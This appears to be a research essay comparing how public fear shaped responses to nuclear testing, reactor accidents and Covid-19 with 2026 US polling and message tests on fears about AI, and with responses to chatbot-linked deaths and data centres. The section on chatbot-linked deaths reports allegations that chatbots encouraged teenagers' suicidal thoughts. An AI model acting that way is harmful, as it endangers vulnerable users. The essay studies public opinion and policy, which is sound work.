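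In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Several accounts give much of the credit to a survey of baby teeth. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, from the UNC School of Public Health, describes the survey's findings as leading to the treaty. Eric Reiss, a doctor who worked on the survey, presented the results to the Senate, and they also reached President Kennedy's science adviser. When Kennedy announced the agreement in July, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones".

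The timing makes the tooth survey look less important. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that activism and the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's temporary halt to testing, which it dates to 1959. But the halt began in the autumn of 1958, before the group had collected its first tooth, and the first results appeared only in 1961. The survey's findings therefore could not have influenced Eisenhower, though general concern about fallout could have. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* acknowledges that Kennedy was already seeking a treaty before the most striking results appeared. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both superpowers another reason to negotiate.

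Fear of fallout may have done more to help the treaty through the Senate, which approved it 80 to 19. About 80% of Americans supported it by September 1963, but Kennedy had spent the summer campaigning for it, so this support also reflected his influence.

The treaty addressed what parents feared much better than it addressed the danger of nuclear war. The average level of strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within about four years. The superpowers carried out hundreds more tests underground, but the public paid much less attention. An AI law could similarly end the harm that people notice, such as chatbots that endanger children, and so remove the pressure to deal with risks they do not notice.

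### Two reactor accidents

Because of fallout, people already associated radiation with cancer and harm to children when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Officials gave conflicting accounts for several days. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident.

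In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear power plants in July 1977. That fell to 46% in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, and to 34% in 1986, after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Some of the first drop may have happened before the accident, since the two polls were 21 months apart. The polls also measured support for new plants rather than fear of nuclear power, and a person could oppose new plants because of their cost.

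President Carter appointed a commission within weeks of the accident, and its October report was very critical of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The regulator stopped issuing operating licences for a time and required better training and emergency plans. The industry created its own institute to inspect plants. These measures followed both the accident and the alarm about it.

The collapse in reactor orders began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, while construction costs and interest rates rose. Regulation was also tightening. The accident may still have helped to prevent a recovery by making new plants more expensive and harder to defend in public.

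Chernobyl was a much worse accident. About 30 people died within three months, and the World Health Organization estimated around 9,000 later cancer deaths, although other researchers dispute that figure. Radioactive dust spread across Europe, and several governments restricted the sale of milk and vegetables. AI Impacts describes a dramatic shift in European opinion against nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a November 1987 referendum, and their government then closed all the country's nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency produced two treaties, one on early notice of accidents and the other on helping countries that suffer them.

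Countries reacted very differently to Chernobyl, and frightened voters seem to have had more influence where acting on their fears was cheap. Italy got only a few per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, so it could afford to close its plants. France got about 70% and kept its reactors running. Americans were less favourable to new plants than ever, but the United States changed comparatively little because it had no new orders to stop and no reactors of the Soviet design.

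Voters had little to do with the treaties that followed the Chernobyl explosion. Governments adopted them five months later, in September 1986, at a special meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union had kept the accident secret until Swedish monitors detected the radiation, so other governments had an obvious reason to want a duty of notification, which few ordinary people would have thought to ask for.

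### Covid-19 and the next pandemic

Covid-19 suggests that deaths and personal exposure are not enough to produce lasting reform. It killed more than 1.1 million Americans, roughly 400 times as many as died in the 11 September attacks. Nearly everyone was at risk, and most people had to change how they lived, but the pandemic did not transform public health.

The public was worried at first. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem, nearly the same share that named terrorism in October 2001. During 2020, the Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds saw the virus as a major threat to the population's health. By February 2024, that share had fallen to 20%.

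The government also mobilized on an enormous scale against the pandemic itself. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, and in May the Trump administration began Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to manufacture vaccines while still developing them. The first vaccines were available by December. Fear, infections and government action all rose within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell which came first. Hospitals were filling up, and governments would have had to respond even if the public had been calm.

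Preparation for the next pandemic went much less well. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to develop vaccines faster, improve laboratories and watch for new diseases, but Congress did not approve the plan. A law passed that December created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but Congress dropped a proposal for an independent inquiry like the 9/11 Commission. In August 2025 the health department cancelled almost $500 million of projects to develop vaccines using mRNA, the technology behind two of the most successful Covid-19 vaccines.

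One explanation is that the request came too late. The Covid-19 emergency lasted so long that officials spent its most frightening period responding to the disease itself. By 2022, most adults had been vaccinated or infected, and people wanted to stop thinking about the virus. In 2001, by contrast, Congress passed its main security laws within ten weeks of the attacks, while many people still expected another attack.

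How people died may also have mattered. The virus killed people one at a time in hospitals and care homes over several years, while the attacks killed thousands on one morning in front of cameras. In Gigerenzer's terms, Covid-19 was not a typical dread risk despite its huge death toll. But this cannot be the whole reason, because these deaths had not prevented a vast emergency response.

Politics is another explanation. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about closing schools, wearing masks and requiring vaccination, and many people came to resent the government's measures more than they feared the virus. After 2001, Americans could at least agree on who had attacked them. The pandemic also produced no equivalent of the airport checkpoint, which voters could see working every time they flew. Better disease surveillance is hard to notice, and nobody knows which pandemics it has prevented.

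### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases. Its entries for dread and vividness are judgements based on the definitions of those terms, because no survey rated all of the events on the standard psychometric scales.

| Case | Dread | Vividness | Personal exposure | Measured fear | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | High for missiles, low for the satellite | Moderate | None yet | Mixed; 13% thought the US dangerously behind | Large: NASA, DARPA, education law, more defence spending |
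| 11 September 2001 | High | Very high | Low for most people | Worry about becoming a victim rose from 24% to 58% | Very large and within weeks |
| Fallout, 1954–63 | High | Low, until people linked it to milk and teeth | Almost universal, at low doses | About half saw a real danger in 1957 | Partial test ban after nine years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | High | High | Local | Support for new plants fell from 69% to 46% | Stricter rules; orders had already collapsed |
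| Chernobyl, 1986 | High | High | Wide in Europe, very low in the US | US support for new plants fell to 34% | Two treaties; Italy closed its plants, France did not |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | Moderate | Moderate | Almost universal | About two-thirds saw a major threat in 2020, 20% in 2024 | Huge emergency effort, weak preparation for the next pandemic |

Personal exposure to harm does not explain how quickly governments responded. Sputnik hurt nobody and led to new institutions within a year, while fallout was in almost every child's bones for years before the test ban treaty. Vividness explains the speed somewhat better, since the fastest response followed the most vivid event, the attacks of 2001. But those attacks were also a deliberate act by a foreign enemy, and Sputnik was a foreign enemy's achievement. Both events gave leaders a rival to defeat, which may have mattered as much as the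 images. Accidents and diseases don't give leaders a rival, and neither would an AI system that failed because of its developer's mistake.

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. The table has almost as many features as events, and writers remember most of these events because something followed from them. A fair test would also include frightening events that led to nothing, which are harder to find because historians have less reason to study them. The polls are also hard to compare. Pollsters asked about victimhood in one case, national prestige in another and power stations in a third, so a 23-point change in one case does not show whether people were more afraid than in another.

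A few cases still count against a simple rule that public fear drives mobilization. Sputnik is evidence that a government can mobilize without mass panic, although the later polls on missiles leave some doubt. Covid-19 shows more clearly that widespread worry and an enormous death toll do not guarantee lasting reform. The Manhattan Project is a clearer example than Sputnik of mobilization without public fear. The United States spent about $2 billion building the atomic bomb during the Second World War, partly because scientists and officials feared Germany would build one first. The public could not have demanded the project, because almost nobody knew it existed.

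## What do people say they fear about AI?

In the autumn of 2026, several pollsters asked Americans what worried them about AI. Most respondents expressed concern, but how many did so and what concerned them most depended heavily on the question.

### Human survival

Questions about the worst outcome produced some of the highest figures. In the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The 73% could include people who think extinction is very unlikely but are still somewhat concerned that it is possible.

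The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on an online poll of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First ran for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. In the poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. That headline overstates the finding, because someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it.

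Both polls came at an unusual time. In the days before the Politico survey, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together. Some respondents may have been reacting to that week's news. About half thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

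Not everyone who saw a danger in AI wanted to pause its development. In the Politico poll, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. At least 15% of respondents therefore saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause. Some may have doubted that a pause would work, and others may have reported a risk without feeling any urgency about it.

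Democrats and Republicans differ less about extinction than about many political issues. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. The gap was wider on the risks of AI in general. In a survey from 18 to 21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

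Liberals have only recently become more worried than conservatives that AI will end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. This fits John Zaller's theory that people take their views on distant issues from politicians they trust, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction. But liberals may also have become more suspicious of AI companies for other reasons. If the trend continues, a future AI incident may alarm liberals much more than conservatives.

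### Misuse and machines acting alone

Americans are more worried about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. 12% gave no opinion, and 2% said without being prompted that there would be no harm.

People whom a survey asks to choose between two dangers may be almost as worried about the one they don't choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports the level of worry about each danger separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to do harm. The German respondents in Brauner and colleagues' study likewise gave their highest risk rating to criminals misusing AI.

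One likely reason is that people can easily think of examples of criminal misuse, because they have read about frauds and hacked accounts, and many have received a scam message. Few people have a comparable memory of an AI system acting against everyone's wishes.

### Politics, jobs and relationships

Chapman University in California surveys Americans about dozens of fears each year, which makes it possible to compare AI with other dangers. The results published on 20 October 2026 put AI in the top ten for the first time. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, as Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) notes, so they show how people felt before the summer's incidents. According to an October 2026 article on Americans' top ten fears on the Japanese website Karapaia, Chapman surveyed 1,221 adults in April, with the following results.

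| Rank | Fear | Share afraid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 61.1% |
| 2 | The US becoming involved in another world war | 58.0% |
| 3 | AI harming the political process | 51.9% |
| 4 | A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% |
| 5 | A loved one dying | 50.6% |
| 6 | Economic or financial collapse | 50.6% |
| 7 | AI hurting the economy | 49.7% |
| 8 | Government tracking of personal data | 48.9% |
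| 9 | Biological warfare | 48.2% |
| 10 | A terrorist attack | 47.3% |

The survey does not support the claim in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) that the ranking shows people fear AI more than a loved one's terminal diagnosis. Third and fourth place were 0.1 percentage points apart, or about one person in a sample of 1,221. The fear of AI hurting the economy ranked below both the illness and the death of a loved one.

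The ranking also counts how many people fear something, regardless of how strongly. In 2025 Chapman offered four answers, from "not afraid" to "very afraid", and its published list combined the top two. The blog Joyful Public Speaking (2025) objected that this shows what most people fear rather than what people fear most. A woman who is very afraid of losing her husband and mildly afraid of AI in elections may count once towards each total.

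AI entered the top ten in 2026 partly because many other fears had become less common. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) shows that 49.2% of Americans were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, which was too few for that year's top ten. In 2026 nearly the same share, 49.7%, feared AI hurting the economy, and that fear ranked seventh. Meanwhile, fear of corrupt officials fell from 69.1% to 61.1%, and fear of biological warfare from 52.3% to 48.2%. Because of such declines, Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story."

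Marketplace reports that the fear of AI hurting the environment ranked 18th, just behind the fear of high medical bills. The fears of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships were also in the top 25. Chapman's respondents were therefore more likely to fear AI's effects on the country's politics and economy than its effects on work or relationships. An existing distrust of politics may have influenced their answers, since corrupt officials have topped the list for 11 years in a row.

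Job loss ranks much higher in surveys about what people expect. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 71% of Americans told Pew in 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, described by Semafor, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within a decade and only 6% expected it to create more. These answers are forecasts, and a retired person, for example, can predict job losses without being afraid of them. TechRadar nonetheless calls job losses the public's biggest fear.

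Anthropic asked about concerns more directly in a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that 64% cited job loss, 56% becoming dependent on AI for thinking, and 52% misinformation. The large sample cannot correct for any bias in the list of topics people had to choose from.

People more readily agree with a gloomy statement about AI than say they are afraid, and this affects survey results on relationships. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults from 18 to 19 June, 72% agreed that AI threatens human connection and authentic relationships. In Chapman's survey, AI harming relationships missed the top ten fears, so fewer than 47.3% must have been afraid of it.

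The surveys used different scales, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking of people's fears about AI. Misuse ranked above machines acting alone in both surveys that compared them. Politics ranked above jobs and relationships when people were asked what they are afraid of, but jobs ranked first when they chose from a list of concerns about AI. Extinction is the hardest to rank, because large majorities call it a concern or a real risk, but that doesn't show whether it worries them more than losing a job would.

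### How wording changes the answers

The results of general questions about AI depend heavily on the answer options. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table compares the results with those of Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) and Quinnipiac's September poll.

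| Survey | Subject of the question | Positive | In between | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Growing use of AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI's effect on society today | 10% | More than half | 35% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Good or harm in people's day-to-day lives | 34% | No such answer reported | 53% |

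The share of positive answers ranges from 9% to 34%. Some of this variation comes from the subject of the question, because a person may like what AI does for them and dislike what it does to society. Much of it probably comes from whether the survey offers a middle answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys for the research site Our World in Data and found that many people take a middle answer when they can, which leaves fewer who report a positive view. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, however the question was worded.

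Asking about one feeling at a time also produces different results. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) from March, 35% of Americans were very or somewhat excited about AI, almost four times the share who told Pew in June that they were more excited than concerned. Both results can be right, because people can be excited about AI and still be more concerned than excited.

Wording also has a large effect on answers to policy questions. The Politico poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Many of the people who chose a pause in the Politico poll might choose something milder if they could, although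 a campaigner could cite that poll as evidence that about half the country wants a pause.

Some survey questions include arguments for the answers they offer. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, asks people to choose between a statement that AI has "tremendous potential" to improve their lives and one that it poses significant risks to their quality of life through job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data. Someone who mainly fears a rogue AI system has no obvious answer to choose.

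Answers about the speed of AI development are more consistent. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, although Pew also let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. YouGov found 63% in July, down from 71% on a similar question in a poll from 9 to 11 May (YouGov, 2026). The belief that AI is moving too fast therefore seems to be real and widespread, but people could hold it with many different fears or with none.

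### Do people who use AI fear it less?

Chapman found that 46% of people who used AI at least once a week were afraid of it harming politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. The researchers could not tell whether using AI had reassured people or whether calmer people were more willing to use it. Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman, thought fear might decline as more people used AI.

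The trend so far gives little support to the prediction that concern will fall as people become familiar with AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT introduced many people to the technology. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, while AI use continued to spread. Among adults under 30, TechRadar reports, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Familiarity may still reassure some people, but news about AI that alarms everyone could offset that effect.

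Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Chapman found the opposite pattern when comparing individuals. Both findings can be true, because rich countries may have more users and also more people with secure lives to lose, even if the users in each country are less fearful than non-users.

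Ipsos also ranks the United States among the most pessimistic countries about AI. Its 2026 survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were generally more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Dong and colleagues' study of AI in six occupations found differences within Asia, with high average fear in India and low fear in Japan, and people in the same country can be excited about AI in general but afraid of an AI judge.

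These differences limit what American polls can show about a global response to an AI incident. *What does the public think about AI?*, a polling review from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns against generalising its findings to other parts of the world because so much of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain.

### How much of this is fear?

Most of these polls asked for a level of concern, a forecast or a view on policy, rather than about fear as an emotion. Verasight came closer by asking whether people agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI", and more Americans reported anxiety than excitement. Even so, people can agree with that statement when polled and then forget about it.

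Chapman used the word "afraid", but its results suggest that respondents interpret it loosely. More people said they were afraid of corrupt officials than of someone they love dying, though presumably few fear the officials more intensely. For many people, "afraid" in a survey probably also means that they disapprove of something and expect it to get worse. AI harming politics fits that meaning well, but it lacks most of the qualities that define a dreaded risk, because it has no obvious victim and need not kill anyone.

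Behaviour is a weaker guide to fear of AI than it was to fear of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Travellers could protect themselves from a hijacking by not flying, but avoiding chatbots does not protect anyone from human extinction or a corrupted election. A frightened person could reasonably keep using AI, so the finding in Quinnipiac's March poll that 51% of Americans used it for research does not show that they are unafraid.

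A better test is how often people think about AI unprompted. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI was not "very front of mind" for the general public. On some questions about AI, up to about a fifth of people tell Pew they are not sure. Many of the rest may form a view only when they hear the question, which would help explain why wording matters so much.

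AI was much less prominent in 2026 than terrorism was in 2001 or the coronavirus was in 2020. Nearly half of Americans named each of those as the country's most important problem at the time. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues in The Argument's survey, and AI came far behind the economy even when AP-NORC let respondents give more answers.

The intensity of feeling about AI may not be so unusual. Even in the first week after the September 11 attacks in 2001, less than a third of Americans expressed a high level of fear. That figure is not directly comparable with the 38% who were very concerned about AI and human survival in September 2026, because they answered a different kind of question. But the response to the 2001 attacks shows that a country can mobilize when only a minority of its people are very frightened.

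The 2026 polls therefore probably measured mostly opinions that people gave because they were asked, along with real fear among a minority of unknown size. The opinions deserve to be taken seriously because they lean the same way in survey after survey and have an understandable basis in distrust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 91% thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. A person can reach both conclusions calmly, and a politician who expects the anger or urgency that followed past disasters may find that most voters are thinking about other things.

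## Do concrete harms move people more than warnings of extinction?

Some campaigners warn voters that AI could end humanity. Others talk about lost jobs, harm to children and higher electricity bills, because people can picture these or have already felt them. Some critics argue that warnings of extinction distract the public from the harm AI already does.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

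In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

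Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about harms AI already causes, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

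Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. The earlier study is from February for capability and from May for likelihood and impact. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

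| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
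| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. The best evidence that they distracted people from those harms was a 0.42-point fall in concern in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in June.

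*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, cites the study as evidence that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that extinction warnings don't distract people from present harms. Extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of present harms in the first study, but the effect was smaller and no longer significant in the third.

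*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that experiments on individuals also cannot show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Someone filling in a questionnaire doesn't have to choose between dangers the way a legislature with time for one AI bill does.

Whichever headlines they read, respondents thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi described them as "much more worried" about present risks. But these questions measured beliefs about AI, not worry. Biased decisions and misinformation already exist, so even someone who worries only about extinction would rate those harms as more likely.

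It is harder to explain why participants thought a catastrophe would have about as much impact as AI's present harms or its benefits. The psychic numbing that Slovic described could be one reason. A ten-point scale may also leave too little room above harms that people already rate highly.

### Which messages make people want to act?

Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on people's beliefs, so it cannot settle which danger is more likely to make them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked about action directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

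Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or take some other action. Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

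This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can rank last and still persuade people. The results also depend on a few sentences per theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, ranked low enough to pull down its theme's average, and an unappealing sentence about extinction could have done the same to the extinction theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, and they favour a strategy based on everyday harms.

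Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI might therefore take an evening course instead of writing to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation for AI. The evidence behind it is also weak, since Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, failed to reproduce a classic experiment in which thinking about death made people defend their worldview. Stories about children who killed themselves also remind people of death, yet the public pays close attention to them. A simpler explanation is that people find it easier to imagine losing a job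 or a child than the end of humanity.

In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) appear to have found that people worry less, not more, when a risk becomes more concrete. They surveyed 139 students, most of them on AI-related courses at one American university. The students rated how concerned they were about 12 named risks, such as "privacy", and how risky they found ten realistic uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits. On a five-point scale, the named risks averaged 3.70 and the realistic uses 2.98. Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk but 3.14 in the smart-home example.

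The scenarios described useful products in concrete terms but did not mention what could go wrong. A student could easily picture the smart home and not notice any danger in it. The result suggests that detail alone does not frighten people, and that they need to see somebody getting hurt or be told that somebody might. However, the survey covered a small and unusual group, and the two sets of questions differed in more than how concrete they were.

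Personal loss may matter more than concreteness. In three survey experiments reported in *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, Chinese internet users became less willing to accept generative AI after reading about its risks. The threat of losing their own property had the largest effect, followed by losses to social welfare. Conflicts between technology and ethics had the smallest effect, perhaps because few people know what such a conflict would mean for them.

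People can also change their minds about a harm without changing what they do. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 people in which one group learned that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills. On average, this group went from expecting the tools to help to expecting them to do harm in the long run. Their demand for the tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose. Parents may not want to be the only ones to give up a tool that other children are using, but may still welcome a rule that applies to everyone.

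Warnings of extinction can persuade people who have time to consider them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and few voters will ever hear the argument at such length.

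A real incident may make warnings of catastrophic AI risk easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to a script about AI risk in July and August 2026. The July script relied on warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had not heard of the hack, and catastrophic risks now struck them as much more plausible.

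Engagious gives no sample size, and the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story may not be the only reason for the result. Still, campaigners may not have to choose between talking about present harms and talking about extinction, because an example of a present harm can make the risk of extinction believable. The July groups also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for them.

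Message tests cannot show whether a message is true. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, criticised the firm Blue Rose Research for testing a political advertisement which said that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF found no credible basis for the figure. A concrete claim about jobs can persuade people and still be wrong, and a campaign that relies on this one may lose its audience if the predicted losses don't happen in that time.

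### Deaths linked to chatbots

People's responses to real harms are better evidence than message tests, which are a poor guide to what people will do. Google searches are one sign of public interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports of particular deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose in August 2025, when parents in California sued OpenAI over the death of their son. The 2023 statement on extinction risk by AI scientists and executives had no comparable effect on searches. But searches partly reflect curiosity about a news story, and someone worried about extinction might type something else.

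Two deaths became especially well known. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility.

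Politicians responded quickly. Garcia and Raine's father testified in the US Senate in September 2025. In October, a year after Garcia sued, California passed a law on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many of these chatbots away from children. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

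Concern about children united officials from both parties. In 2025, according to the State of Connecticut, a coalition that included nearly every state attorney general wrote to 13 AI companies asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected when Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 and tried to sell its users' conversations. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million that belonged to minors. Some of these users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with the chatbots.

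The objections had some effect. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine how the sale would affect privacy, and in December Character.AI announced that the winning bidder would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

These cases involved a named child, a grieving parent who could testify and a company to blame, all of which warnings of extinction lack. Experiments on whether people respond more strongly to identifiable victims have had mixed results, but a reader with a teenage son has more reason to be frightened by Adam Raine's death than by a charity appeal. Years of argument about social media had also prepared legislators to act, and they might have responded more slowly if chatbots had been the first technology to worry parents. Attorneys general can act because a case is popular or legally strong, so their letters are weak evidence of how afraid the public was.

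### Data centres on the ballot

Far more people have encountered AI through data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run it. Residents complain that they raise electricity bills, use a lot of water and make constant noise. In November 2025, anger about the cost of power helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey, according to Fortune (2025).

A year later, on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict construction, by CNBC's count. The news site Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. This is the clearest case of Americans acting against AI in large numbers, but the places that held votes were probably those where opponents had already organised.

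Polls also show that opposition is common and growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reports that opposition among voters rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% by summer 2026.

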